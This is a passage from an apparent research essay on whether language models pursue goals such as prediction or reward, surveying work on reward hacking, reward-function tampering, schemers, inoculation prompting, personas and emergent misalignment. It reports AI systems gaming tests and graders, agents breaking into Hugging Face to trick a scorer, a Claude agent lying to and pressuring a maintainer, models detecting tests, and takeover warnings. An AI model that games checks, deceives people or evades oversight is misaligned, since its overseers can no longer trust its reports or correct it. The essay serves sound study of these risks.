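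Langosco and colleagues also propose a way to check whether a system that fails is still pursuing a goal. They compare how probable its path would be if it were heading for some goal with how probable it would be if it were following a fixed rule with no goal. In examples on a small grid, the method gave a probability of more than 99.9% that a path leading efficiently to the wrong square was goal-directed. For a path from a system that had merely memorised its moves, the probability was about 7%. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in complex settings, which would make it hard to apply to a chatbot.

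Small changes to the training levels largely fixed the problem. Placing the coin at random in 2% of them greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), another replication, spread coins over the rightmost fifth of each level, which was enough to produce an agent that could find coins anywhere. In all these experiments the agent was rewarded for getting the coin, so what it came to pursue depended on the levels as well as the reward.

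These were small networks trained by reinforcement to play a game, rather than trained on text. In the path-finding puzzle, networks trained on next-token prediction failed in a similar way, learning to follow an arm of the map to its end whether or not the goal was there. We can't tell from either case what a large model trained on varied text will aim at, but they do show that a network can perform perfectly in training while pursuing the wrong thing, or nothing in particular.

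### Are people trained by prediction too?

Scott Alexander's argument in the Astral Codex Ten post is that calling a language model "just a next-token predictor" mixes up levels that we easily keep apart in people. His comparison runs roughly as follows:

| Level | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| What shaped the learner | Evolution, which favoured reproduction | Companies, which want profit |
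| How it learns | Predicting the next sensation | Predicting the next token |
| What it learns | Knowledge of the world, methods of arithmetic | Much the same |
| How this works underneath | Ring-shaped patterns of brain activity that track location | Curves that track the number of characters in a line |

Evolution shaped the human brain, but someone adding up a bill isn't thinking about reproduction. Alexander says the same is true of learning. Children learn to add partly because it lets them predict what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but an adult who is adding isn't trying to predict a teacher. A model that learned arithmetic by predicting text may likewise be doing arithmetic without trying to predict text.

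The claim about children rests on predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and learns from its errors. The theory is influential but contested, and even if it is correct, prediction may explain only part of how people learn, since they also learn from pleasure, pain and explicit instruction. Alexander says that predictive coding resembles next-token training closely but not exactly, and admits that the addition example is oversimplified.

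His main point doesn't depend on predictive coding. The line-break mechanism in Claude shows that training on prediction can produce a method of counting, and evolution has produced many abilities through selection that don't involve thinking about offspring. If predictive coding turned out to be wrong, he would have to give up only the claim that people are predictors in the same sense as language models.

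The argument gives weaker support to the claim that models never try to predict. The objective that shaped a system can also become one of the system's own aims. Evolution selects for reproduction, for example, and many people want children, even though they don't think about reproduction while they add up a bill.

Active inference, a theory related to predictive coding, holds that the brain reduces its prediction errors both by improving its predictions and by acting to make them come true. When someone reaches for a cup, on this account, the brain predicts the feeling of the cup in the hand, and the arm moves until the prediction is right. If the theory is right, prediction is part of how people act as well as how they learn, so comparing models to people gives no reason to think that models only predict passively.

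In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) apply active inference to language models. They regard a model's outputs as actions, because people read them and act on them, and some end up on the web, where developers may later collect them as training text. They think language models differ from animals mainly in that this feedback loop is slow and mostly open. An animal senses the effects of its movements at once, while a language model's training rarely includes the effects of what it wrote.

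### Would a predictor steer the conversation?

Suppose a model were trying to keep its prediction loss low over a whole conversation, including the user's part. When a user asks for help with a poem, the model could suggest an image and ask what comes next in the poem, or it could ask the user to type out the numbers from one to a hundred. If the user's next 100 tokens would add 3 nats of loss each in the first case and 0.05 in the second, the totals would be 300 and 5 nats, so the model would ask for the numbers. Its own text would also be dull, because a model's average loss on tokens drawn from its own probabilities is the entropy of those probabilities, which it could reduce to zero by repeating one word with complete certainty.

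Assistants don't generally behave like this. They help with the poem and ask open questions. Models do sometimes get stuck repeating a phrase, especially when the program always picks the most likely token, but this can happen without any aim.

The behaviour of assistants is evidence against the idea that they try to minimise their loss by any available means, but not against the idea that they have the more modest aim of giving accurate probabilities for whatever comes next. A system with either aim would make the same predictions unless those predictions could affect the outcome. *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions* (Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen, 2025) calls systems whose predictions influence the world "performative" and urges more research into managing them.

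Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, work out the mathematics. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI announces a probability $p$ that a bank will suffer a run, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. The probability of a run then becomes

$$f(p)=p-\tfrac{3}{2}\,(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9)$$

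An announcement of 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9 makes itself exactly true. If we score the AI by cross-entropy, its average loss is as follows:

| Announced probability of a run | Resulting probability | Average loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.25 |

A forecaster that tried only to minimize its loss would announce 0.97. That would make a bank run nearly certain, and the prediction would still be inaccurate. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring prediction almost never matches the probability it brings about.

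Gradient descent would not lead to 0.97 if each step treated the outcomes as given. Under cross-entropy, the average push on a probability is the true frequency minus the probability, which here is $f(p)-p$. If the announced probability starts at 0.7, the resulting probability of a run is about 0.72, so training raises the announced probability until it reaches 0.9. If it starts at 0.5, the resulting probability is about 0.48, so training lowers it to 0.1. Training like this ends in a prediction that matches the probability it produces, and the bank's chance of surviving depends on where training started. Oesterheld and colleagues show more generally that several forms of repeated training, including repeated gradient descent, lead to predictions that are self-fulfilling or close to it.

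Pretraining gives steering no advantage, because teacher forcing fixes the text in advance. It even works against steering, because a model that gave extra probability to a dull continuation to bring it about would predict the real text worse. A tendency to steer could escape this pressure only if it appeared when the model was generating text and not when it was training on human-written text.

Training models on their own outputs might change this. Kulveit and colleagues expect such training to happen when model-written text on the web enters the next model's training data, when developers fine-tune a model on its conversations with users, or when a model learns continuously while in use. They predict that as these feedback loops tighten, models will learn to change the world to fit their predictions.

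The loop alone isn't enough, though, because a gradient step would also have to credit the model for having made the text predictable. Suppose a model writes a very predictable web page and its successor trains on it. The successor's loss on the page is low, but the step only adjusts the weights to predict that page better. It doesn't strengthen whatever made the earlier model write predictably. If a model trains on unfiltered samples of its own text, the first gradient step is zero on average, for the same reason that a baseline doesn't change the average policy gradient.

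Text could still become more predictable by chance. A word with a probability of 1% has about a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 samples, and a model trained only on those samples may then hardly ever use it. Over many generations, rare words would disappear even though no model tried to remove them.

Reinforcement could favour steering users towards predictable answers if the reward for a reply included how well the model predicted the user's answer, because replies that led to predictable answers would become more likely. Developers could unintentionally have the same effect by repeatedly releasing whichever version had the lowest loss on its recent conversations.

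Even this training might produce only a habit, such as asking yes-or-no questions. Researchers could test for this by pairing the model with users who answer such questions with long, rambling stories. A model with only the habit would keep asking them, while a model that was trying to make the conversation predictable would switch to something else.

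## Whether training by reward produces a model that seeks reward

Unlike pretraining, reinforcement learning scores what the model itself writes and does, so a model that wanted a high score could look for ways to get one. Many researchers once took almost for granted that enough of this training would produce a model that wants reward. Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* is the best-known argument against that view, though Turner has since revised part of the argument because of language models.

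### What reward strengthens

Turner defines a reward optimiser by its choices. Suppose training has rewarded an agent for eating pizza. The agent is a reward optimiser if it would reliably choose getting the reward without the pizza over eating the pizza without the reward, whether or not it represents reward internally.

The essay's main example is an agent that learns to put rubbish in a bin. A person presses a button each time it succeeds, and the press triggers an update to its weights. The argument runs roughly as follows:

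1. Reward strengthens the computations that led to it.
2. While the agent is learning, those computations are about rubbish, such as recognising a piece of it and picking it up.
3. Training therefore produces an agent that deals with rubbish.
4. If the agent later finds out what the button does, it will judge the idea of pressing it by the aims it already has. Pressing the button would train it to press buttons and leave the rubbish on the floor, so it has a reason not to.

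The last step requires the agent to care about rubbish beyond the present moment and to foresee how it would be changed by an update. An agent with only a loose collection of habits might press the button by chance, and the update would then make it more likely to press again. Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent can foresee the consequences.

People who expect reward optimisers often argue that training selects for high reward. Turner replies that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets a reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects equally for seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red objects. This happened with the CoinRun agent, which could get as much reward in training by running to the end of each level as by looking for the coin. Turner's reply doesn't rule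 out that a model seeks reward, but we can't infer that it does merely because training selected it for getting reward.

### Programs that do optimise reward

Some programs choose their actions by expected reward. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, is rewarded for winning. It explores possible continuations of a game and favours moves with a high estimated chance of winning. A program that samples ten responses from a language model and returns the one with the highest score also searches for reward, although the language model inside it doesn't. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to policy gradient methods that don't plan ahead with a model of their surroundings. Developers commonly use such methods to train language models.

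The writer gwern argues that the claim fails even there, because a training method that doesn't plan can produce a network that does. His example is a choice between two levers, one of which gives a reward of 1 and the other nothing. A simple network with no input learns to pull the left lever, which gives the reward. If the rewards are then swapped, it keeps pulling the left lever until further training slowly reverses the habit. A second network is trained in the same way, except that it sees the rewards it has received so far, and the rewards are swapped from time to time during training. After a swap, this network pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times and then changes over, even without further updates to its weights.

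The second network does follow reward, and an ordinary policy gradient method produced it. But unlike the agent in Turner's example, it received its rewards as input, and tracking them helped it get more reward in training because the levers kept changing. Common methods don't show a language model its reward. The second network also had no task apart from getting reward, so nobody could offer it Turner's choice between the two. The example shows that the training method doesn't determine whether a model seeks reward, but not what happens when a model learns a task that people describe to it in words.

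### Gaming a test and seeking reward

Language models often write code that passes the tests without solving the problem, for example by checking for the tested inputs and returning the expected outputs. People usually call this reward hacking, and many took it as proof that Turner had been wrong. Turner replies that the term, as Dario Amodei and colleagues defined it in 2016, covers two things. One is specification gaming, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well on a task. The other is trying to raise the reward for its own sake, for instance by rewriting the reward function to always return the largest possible number. Turner's essay was about the second, and he thinks almost all the observed cases are specification gaming.

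A model's written reasoning often doesn't show whether the model seeks reward for its own sake. If a model writes that it should do something "to get higher reward", it may be seeking reward for its own sake. But it may also be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating the way people write about AI, or treating reward as a means to something else.

As evidence, Turner cites an Anthropic study by Carson Denison and colleagues, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). They trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, from flattering a user's political views to altering a checklist so unfinished work looked complete. Then they gave it access to what looked like its own training code, including the function that computed its reward. Turner writes that the model changed the function in 8 of 33,000 trials. Anthropic's summary gives 45 of 32,768, which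 is still only about 0.14%.

Turner had predicted that such tampering would be rare, and both figures fit that prediction. However, a comparison model that hadn't been trained on the series of tasks never tampered in 100,000 trials, so learning to game easier tasks had made tampering somewhat more likely. The low rate is also weak evidence about motive. A model might leave the function alone because it doesn't seek reward, because it expects to be caught, or because it doesn't consider tampering.

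Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he believed in 2022. The original argument assumed that an agent early in training has learned nothing about reward, so it has no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. This is plausible for a robot that starts from nothing, but a language model is trained on text about reinforcement learning before its own reinforcement learning begins, so its reasoning may mention reward from the start. That text also includes many stories in which clever AI systems chase reward, and the model may behave the same way because it identifies itself as such a system. Turner adds that it would probably be easy to deliberately make a language model seek reward, perhaps just by telling it to.

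He still predicts that reinforcement learning won't produce one spontaneously, and has set out what would prove him wrong. Somebody would have to publish a result about a trained model that meets three conditions:

- Given a clear choice, it takes a higher reward with the task undone over a finished task with no higher reward, more than 70% of the time and in varied situations.
- It learned this from standard reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximise reward or examples of doing so.
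- It tries to influence the reward signal itself, by tampering with it or by deceiving whatever assigns it.

A second prediction is that the behaviour would come from stereotypes about AI in the training text rather than from reinforcement learning. This would be wrong if a model that had never read about AI behaved the same way, or if good evidence traced the behaviour to reinforcement learning.

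The third condition makes the first prediction harder to refute than it looks. Turner acknowledges that a model could choose actions for the sake of reward without interfering with the mechanism that assigns it, and that nobody knows how to test for this reliably. Such a model would be seeking reward in the ordinary sense, but it would not refute the prediction.

### Several motives for the same behaviour

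Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, treat reward-seeking as one of several motives that training could favour. They define a motive for X as anything in the model that pushes it towards actions the model predicts will bring about X. They use the word to predict behaviour and make no claim about how the network is built. A motive gains influence during training if it leads to behaviour that gets it selected.

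Their example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from a reward model, a separate network that imitates people's ratings. Suppose one of ten tests is wrong and the reward model gives up to five points. An agent trying to write correct code passes nine tests and loses a point from the reward model for admitting that the tenth fails, so its reward is 13. To get 15, an agent has to add a special case for the wrong test and write a confident summary. At least three kinds of motive would lead an agent to do this.

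The agent might seek reward and have worked out that this behavior earns it. It might have no general aim, only separate tendencies to make tests pass and to sound confident. Or it might want something far in the future, such as a world full of paperclips, and behave well in training so that people will keep and use it. Mallen and Shlegeris call the last kind of agent a schemer. All three get 15 points, so the reward can't distinguish between them.

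A simple calculation shows what follows. The population model that links reinforcement learning with evolution works for motives as well as for responses. Each motive has a share $p$ of the influence over the agent's behaviour, and its reward $r$ acts as its fitness. After training for a time $t$, the ratio between any two shares is

$$\frac{p_1(t)}{p_2(t)}=\frac{p_1(0)}{p_2(0)}\,e^{(r_1-r_2)\,t}$$

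When two motives earn the same reward, the exponential equals 1 and their ratio never changes. Suppose the agent starts out mostly wanting to write correct code:

| Motive | Reward | Share at the start | Share at $t=1$ | Share at $t=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing correct code | 13 | 90% | 54.9% | 2.2% |
| Separate tendencies | 15 | 9% | 40.6% | 88.0% |
| Seeking reward | 15 | 1% | 4.5% | 9.8% |

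Training almost eliminates the motive the developers wanted, but the separate tendencies remain nine times as influential as reward-seeking throughout. If the two starting shares had been reversed, the same training would have produced a reward-seeker. In a real network, motives aren't separate types. They share weights, so an update to one can change another, but the starting point should still matter.

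What the model brings to training may therefore determine which of several equally rewarded motives it acquires. Mallen and Shlegeris discuss several considerations that point in different directions. A single general motive such as seeking reward may take fewer weights to represent than a long list of tendencies, and the agent can apply it to unfamiliar tasks. Separate tendencies are faster to act on, because the agent doesn't have to work out each time which action will earn reward. The consideration in favor of schemers is that a great many long-term aims would lead an agent to behave well in training. Nobody knows how to weigh these considerations, so the theory is more useful for listing possible motives than for predicting which one training will produce.

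The motive developers intended can also persist even though it earns less reward. In the table it still has more than half the influence at $t=1$, and developers stop training before a model earns all the reward it could. Mallen and Shlegeris note that many current models probably finish training without ever having tried some kinds of gaming that would have earned reward, and reinforcement can't strengthen what a model never tries. They also acknowledge that the order of events could matter more than it does in their theory. If training penalises an agent a few times for a clumsy trick, the agent may never try a subtler version that would have worked.

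Motives that produce the same behaviour in training can produce different behaviour elsewhere. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from January 2026, describes "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer a model full control over its own training in an isolated container. An agent that cares only about its current reward should accept and set that reward to the maximum, even though this reveals its motive. An agent that mainly wants to be deployed should refuse, because developers probably wouldn't deploy a model that had accepted.

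These tests resemble Turner's choice between the reward and the pizza, but they work only if the model believes the offer, and it may suspect that the developers will train it not to accept. If they do train models on such tests, a reward-seeker may learn to distrust the offers. The training might also favour an agent that wants to be deployed and hides it, which would be harder to detect.

### The same answers under different instructions

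If what a model brings to training affects what it learns, it should learn different things from identical responses when it approaches them differently. In October 2025, two groups tested this by changing only the instructions in the training data, a method they call inoculation prompting.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer mathematics problems in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then used Spanish and capitals for other questions too. When the researchers added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to the training examples and removed it after training, the model answered in English, but still often in capitals. In another experiment, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French, and the model later used Spanish about 60% of the time and French about 40%. When only the Spanish examples included the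 instruction, the model reliably answered in French.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues applied the method to specification gaming in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). They trained Qwen 2 7B, a small base model, on programs that passed the one test shown in the prompt by returning a fixed value. Without special instructions, the model learned to write such programs too. In other training runs, they added an instruction asking for this behavior, such as one saying that the code should pass the given test and fail everywhere else. With two of the four instructions they tried, the trained model solved more problems correctly than it had before training, even though every program in the training data returned a fixed value. It had presumably learned from the examples how to follow a request and write valid code.

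Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction works by making the behaviour less surprising. This fits the arithmetic of a gradient step, in which the push on a correct token is one minus its probability. If a model gives the first Spanish word of an answer a probability of 0.05, the push is 0.95. If an instruction to speak Spanish has raised that probability to 0.9, the push is only 0.1, so training has little left to change.

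On this explanation, instructions that bring out a behaviour more strongly before training should also do more to prevent the model from learning it. Wichers and colleagues measured the correlation:

| What the training data taught | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Rating restaurant reviews higher when they mention ambiance | 0.90 |
| Writing toxic replies on Reddit | 0.69 |
| Agreeing with a user's solution to a mathematics problem | 0.57 |
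| Gaming tests (Mixtral, an instruction-tuned model) | 0.57 |

Qwen 2 is an exception. None of the instructions made it game the tests before training, probably because a base model isn't used to following instructions, but they still worked. It may have learned to connect the gaming with the instruction during training. The exact wording can also matter a great deal. When the aim was to prevent a model from learning to agree with users who are wrong, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

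The training may tie the behaviour to a context rather than remove it. In two of the six models Wichers and colleagues tested, the method made the model more willing to behave badly when asked. *Conditional misalignment*, a 2026 paper, raises the more general concern that common remedies can leave bad behaviour in place but hidden until some feature of the prompt brings it out.

Both groups fine-tuned models on example responses, so these results don't directly concern reward. They are still relevant because a policy gradient step on a successful response also makes that response more likely given its prompt. Mallen and Shlegeris describe the method as a way of making the intended motive earn high reward. Suppose the coding agent's instructions say that passing every test is all that matters. An agent motivated to do what people ask will then add the special case and get 15 points, so the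 reward no longer favours a worse motive over that one.

### Correct answers that taught gaming

Inoculation prompting can keep a model from learning a bad habit from bad examples. A model can also learn a bad habit from good examples, as Azarbal and colleagues (2025) found with GPT-4o-mini in *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*. They gave the model coding problems in which one of the tests was wrong, and told it to pass the tests even if that meant adding a special case, or it wouldn't be rewarded. The model gamed 28% of the problems. The researchers discarded those responses and trained the model on the remaining honest solutions, without the instruction.

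After training, the model gamed the tests significantly more often on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers left the instruction in place during training, it gamed the tests less often, as one would expect from training on honest solutions.

The cause seems to be the reasoning that the model wrote before each solution. In one problem, the model had to write a function that returns the smallest of three numbers, and a test wrongly expected 20 for 10, 20 and 0. The model pointed out the mistake in its reasoning and discussed working around it with a special case, then wrote a correct function. The response counted as honest, but training on it also made that kind of reasoning more likely. Half of the accepted responses mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% pointed out that one was wrong.

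When Azarbal and colleagues trained other OpenAI models on the same responses, gaming increased in GPT-4o but decreased in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had gamed a lot to begin with. Those two still gamed more than they did after training with the instruction left in. So the responses push a model towards some intermediate rate of gaming, whether it starts above or below that rate.

Turner, who suggested the experiment, thinks it supports the view that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. In the discussion of *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, one reader objects that this treats two claims as one. Training on a written line of reasoning clearly makes the model more likely to write similar reasoning. It is less clear whether training also strengthens the hidden computation that produced those words, because the gradient favours whatever change most easily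 makes the words more likely, and that change could strengthen a different computation. The experiment tests the first claim, but Turner's essay depends more on the second.

Another reader suggested training on the solutions without the reasoning, to show how much of the effect comes from the reasoning. The final dataset was also small, at 146 responses. The researchers don't think this mechanism explains why leading models game tests today, but their result shows that a model can learn to game tests even when its training didn't reward gaming. The result doesn't suggest that the model was seeking reward, since it had received none for considering a special case.

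### Evidence from 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research read the agents' reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents most often joined the break-in to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it.

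This comes closer to reward-seeking than returning a fixed value to pass a test, because the agents were interested in the scorer itself. It partly meets Turner's third condition, which requires an attempt to influence the reward signal. But a test score isn't necessarily a reward in the technical sense, since developers can test a model without updating its weights. The agents also wrongly believed that the scorer would fail them for obvious cheating. An agent with that belief would have had a reason to study the scorer even if it only wanted to complete its assignment. The agents didn't have to choose between a high score and a finished task, so we can't tell from the incident which they would have chosen.

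Some of the behaviour is evidence against the simplest kind of reward-seeking. A few agents deliberately ended their own runs so that the others could find out how the scorer reacted. An agent that cared only about its own score would have no reason to do this unless it had already given up on getting a good one. These agents may have cared about the group's success, or may just have gone along with a shared project. The investigators worked mainly from the agents' written reasoning, which is good evidence of what the agents were doing, but Turner points out that it may not show what they ultimately wanted.

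In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who pioneered training language models on human ratings, warned in a series of lectures in Toronto of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By takeover he meant AI systems pursuing goals that people can no longer stop them from pursuing. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), part of the reasoning is that training gives models an incentive to score highly rather than to help people, and that they are learning to game the grading.

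The warning applies even if models don't want reward. If training rewards gaming, it can favour a schemer or a bundle of bad habits as easily as a reward-seeker, and Christiano's main example doesn't distinguish between them. In a safety test by the UK AI Security Institute, a Claude agent lied to the maintainer of a software project and invented a supporter to pressure them. The agent had been set a challenge, and a person was an obstacle to completing it. The example shows how far the agent would go to complete a task, but not whether it cared about the task, the score or something else.

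The right response depends on the model's motive. Better grading would remove much of the advantage of gaming, so a model whose habits came from bad grading should improve. A schemer would also behave well under better grading, but for its own reasons. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) summarises an interview in which Christiano expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but doesn't give any single current approach a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control.

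Christiano also said in Toronto that models can detect when people are testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what the evaluator seems to be looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). This makes it harder to find out what a model seeks. If a model turns down an offer of reward without having to do the task, it may not seek reward, or it may have detected that the offer was a test.

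## The predictor and the character it produces

Asking what a model seeks assumes that the model itself has aims. Some researchers separate the network from the characters whose words it produces, and attribute aims only to the characters, because one network can write both sides of a quarrel over rent between a landlord and a tenant without appearing to want the rent both raised and lowered.

### Simulators and role play

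The 2022 blog post *Simulators*, by the pseudonymous writer janus, sets out this view by comparing a base model to the laws of physics. The same laws govern a rolling stone and a cat stalking a bird, and they favour neither animal. Similarly, a base model applies one learned rule to every text, whether it produces a character with a goal, a rival who wants the opposite, or a table of rainfall figures. janus calls the model a simulator and the things it produces simulacra.

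According to janus, a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any aims and any level of skill up to its own. The next-token loss is consistent with this claim because it depends on how well the model predicts a character, not on how sensible the character is. A model that could write only wise characters would have a high loss on comic novels with foolish ones.

The writer gwern remarked that people who use GPT-3 for long enough come to see it as an agent that cares only about playing roles. janus replies that this adds an actor behind the roles, for which there is no evidence. An agent that valued correct prediction should steer towards predictable text and also resist being switched off, since it can't predict anything after that. This is a reasonable argument against an actor with far-reaching aims. But janus's description applies to a model only insofar as training has given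 it the objective of prediction and nothing else, so it can't prove that a particular model has no other aims.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, compare a chatbot to an improvising actor who finds out who the character is while playing it. They illustrate this with a game of twenty questions, in which a person asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks it some yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks for the answer. If the person regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers, because it had never settled on one. Shanahan and colleagues think that a model likewise keeps many possible characters open, and that each line of the conversation rules some of them out.

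A model can commit itself in advance, though. Shanahan and colleagues note that it could record the object in a hidden monologue, which reasoning models now write routinely. Claude's early choice of "rabbit" as a rhyme was also a commitment, on a smaller scale.

They also regenerate replies to distinguish kinds of false statement. A model that is making something up will give a different answer each time. A model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup will keep answering that France are the champions, as an honest person in 2018 would have. A model playing a dishonest car dealer may also give any one buyer consistent answers, but it will lie about the car's age to a buyer who knows only the mileage, and about the mileage to a buyer who knows only the age.

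They argue that the simulator itself has no beliefs or goals, and that with a chatbot "it is role-play all the way down". They add that this is little comfort to someone who has sent real money to a chatbot that was only playing a swindler. They were writing about base models, and warn that the distinction between simulator and character may start to break down after reinforcement learning.

### The persona selection model

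Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, apply the idea to finished assistants such as Claude, which their employer, Anthropic, develops. They argue that a network learns during pretraining to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and fictional AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. They consider it risky to attribute beliefs and goals to the network but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, as readers do with a character in a novel.

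The theory predicts that training on an example will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that response to that prompt. For instance, researchers have found that a model trained to use archaic names for birds may also state that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century. Inoculation prompting is also consistent with the theory, since writing insecure code on request is not a sign of bad character.

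Characters from pretraining can also appear in a model's responses when nothing in post-training obviously encouraged them. Marks and colleagues started a response for Claude Opus 4 with words about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued that the goal was making paperclips. They find it very implausible that anything in post-training encouraged this goal. Paperclips are a stock example in writing about dangerous AI, so a network completing a sentence about an AI character's secret goal would be likely to mention them.

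### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. They named this effect emergent misalignment, and it did more than any other result to draw attention to personas.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced this at OpenAI and extended it to models trained on wrong answers in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. They tested the models on 44 questions and counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intention to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme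 and counterfeiting. Models trained on correct answers in the same subjects did not become misaligned.

Training with rewards had the same effect as training on examples. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. A reward is a single number and contains no information about how villains talk, so the researchers suggest that the training drew on something the model already represented. In its written reasoning, the trained model sometimes referred to another persona, such as a "bad boy".

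To look for such representations, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a network's activity into features, on GPT-4o's pretraining text. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the bad training, then the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest of these responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary documents. Adding this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine concern sarcasm.

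These results suggest a simple mechanism. If a feature for villains makes bad advice more probable, strengthening it lowers the loss on examples of bad advice, and the villain's other habits come with it. In terms of probability, the examples are evidence about who is writing. Suppose that, before training, a model divides its probability among three kinds of programmer as follows (the figures are invented):

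| Programmer | Chance of writing such code | Probability at the start | After one example | After five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and honest | 0.1% | 97% | 12.8% | 0% |
| Careless | 20% | 2.9% | 76.6% | 2.8% |
| Malicious | 80% | 0.1% | 10.6% | 97.2% |

A sceptic could object that most insecure code comes from careless people, so the persona theory could equally well have explained a model that merely became careless. In the table, however, the number of careless programmers matters less than how likely each kind of programmer is to write code like the examples. If a malicious programmer wrote such code only 10% of the time, a careless one would be the more probable source. The theory therefore predicts misalignment only when combined with an estimate of these likelihoods, and Marks and colleagues were explaining results they already knew.

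The table also shows that fine-tuning isn't exact Bayesian updating. If it were, five independent examples would make the malicious-programmer hypothesis almost certain, but after 6,000 examples of insecure code, GPT-4o still answered most of the test questions acceptably. Training on correct code also removed nearly all of the misalignment in only 35 small steps.

Later work also supports the idea that persona features come from pretraining text. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, induced misalignment rates of up to 62% in open models by adding single features. They searched a million web documents for text that activates these features and found stories about villains and domination. The texts that activate a feature are not necessarily the ones that gave rise to it.

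However, the misaligned model may not have a well-defined character. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the persona selection model doesn't predict how coherent the new persona will be, or whether it will account for all the model's behaviour. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), researchers asked models to answer questionnaires in character. After training on harmful data, the models chose extreme ratings more often and answered less consistently when asked the same question again in the same role. Inside Qwen3-235B, the differences between personas also spanned fewer dimensions than before. So the training had damaged the models' ability to play characters, as well as changing which character they played.

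Other explanations don't involve a persona. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes one by Wyse and colleagues, in which fine-tuning makes a model follow instructions more readily and interpret the user's prompt as having hostile intent.

### The Assistant axis

Emergent misalignment shows what happens when training pushes a model towards a bad character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the ordinary Assistant among a model's other characters. They listed 275 roles, such as consultant, bard and ghost, and had three open models answer 240 questions in each role under five instructions. They discarded responses that didn't take on the role and averaged the hidden states over the rest, which gave a point in space for each role. They then found the directions in which the points differed most.

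In all three models, the main direction had fantastical characters at one end and roles such as reviewer and consultant at the other. On a scale where the most extreme roles are at 0 and 1, the default Assistant was within 0.03 of the consultant end, but on each of the next nine directions it was at least 0.27 from either end.

This arrangement may partly reflect the method. Every point except the Assistant came from an instruction to play a role, and the filter removed responses in which the model didn't play it. The main direction could therefore measure how much a model is acting. An experiment on base models makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. Lu and colleagues added the direction from the average role to the Assistant, which they call the Assistant axis, to the activity of two base models while the models completed sentences such as "My job is to". The completions described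 more therapists and consultants and fewer religious callings, so the base models already had a direction for helpful professionals, which post-training could use.

Moving a finished model along the axis changes the identity it presents. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen 3 32B that it was a debugger and asked its name, it replied that it was Qwen, a language model. When they moved it along the axis, away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years' experience.

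Conversation can also move a model away from the Assistant. In simulated chats of up to 15 turns, models stayed close to the Assistant when helping with code or writing, but drifted in conversations about a user's emotional problems or the nature of AI. The user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next response fell on the axis.

A model can move far from the Assistant without behaving badly. An angel and a demon are about equally far from it, but a model playing the demon gives more harmful answers. Still, responses near the Assistant's end were very rarely harmful. When Lu and colleagues stopped models from moving further away than a typical Assistant response, harmful answers to prompts that used a persona to get round the model's safeguards fell by nearly 60%, and the models did no worse on tests of ability.

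### Post-training as conditioning

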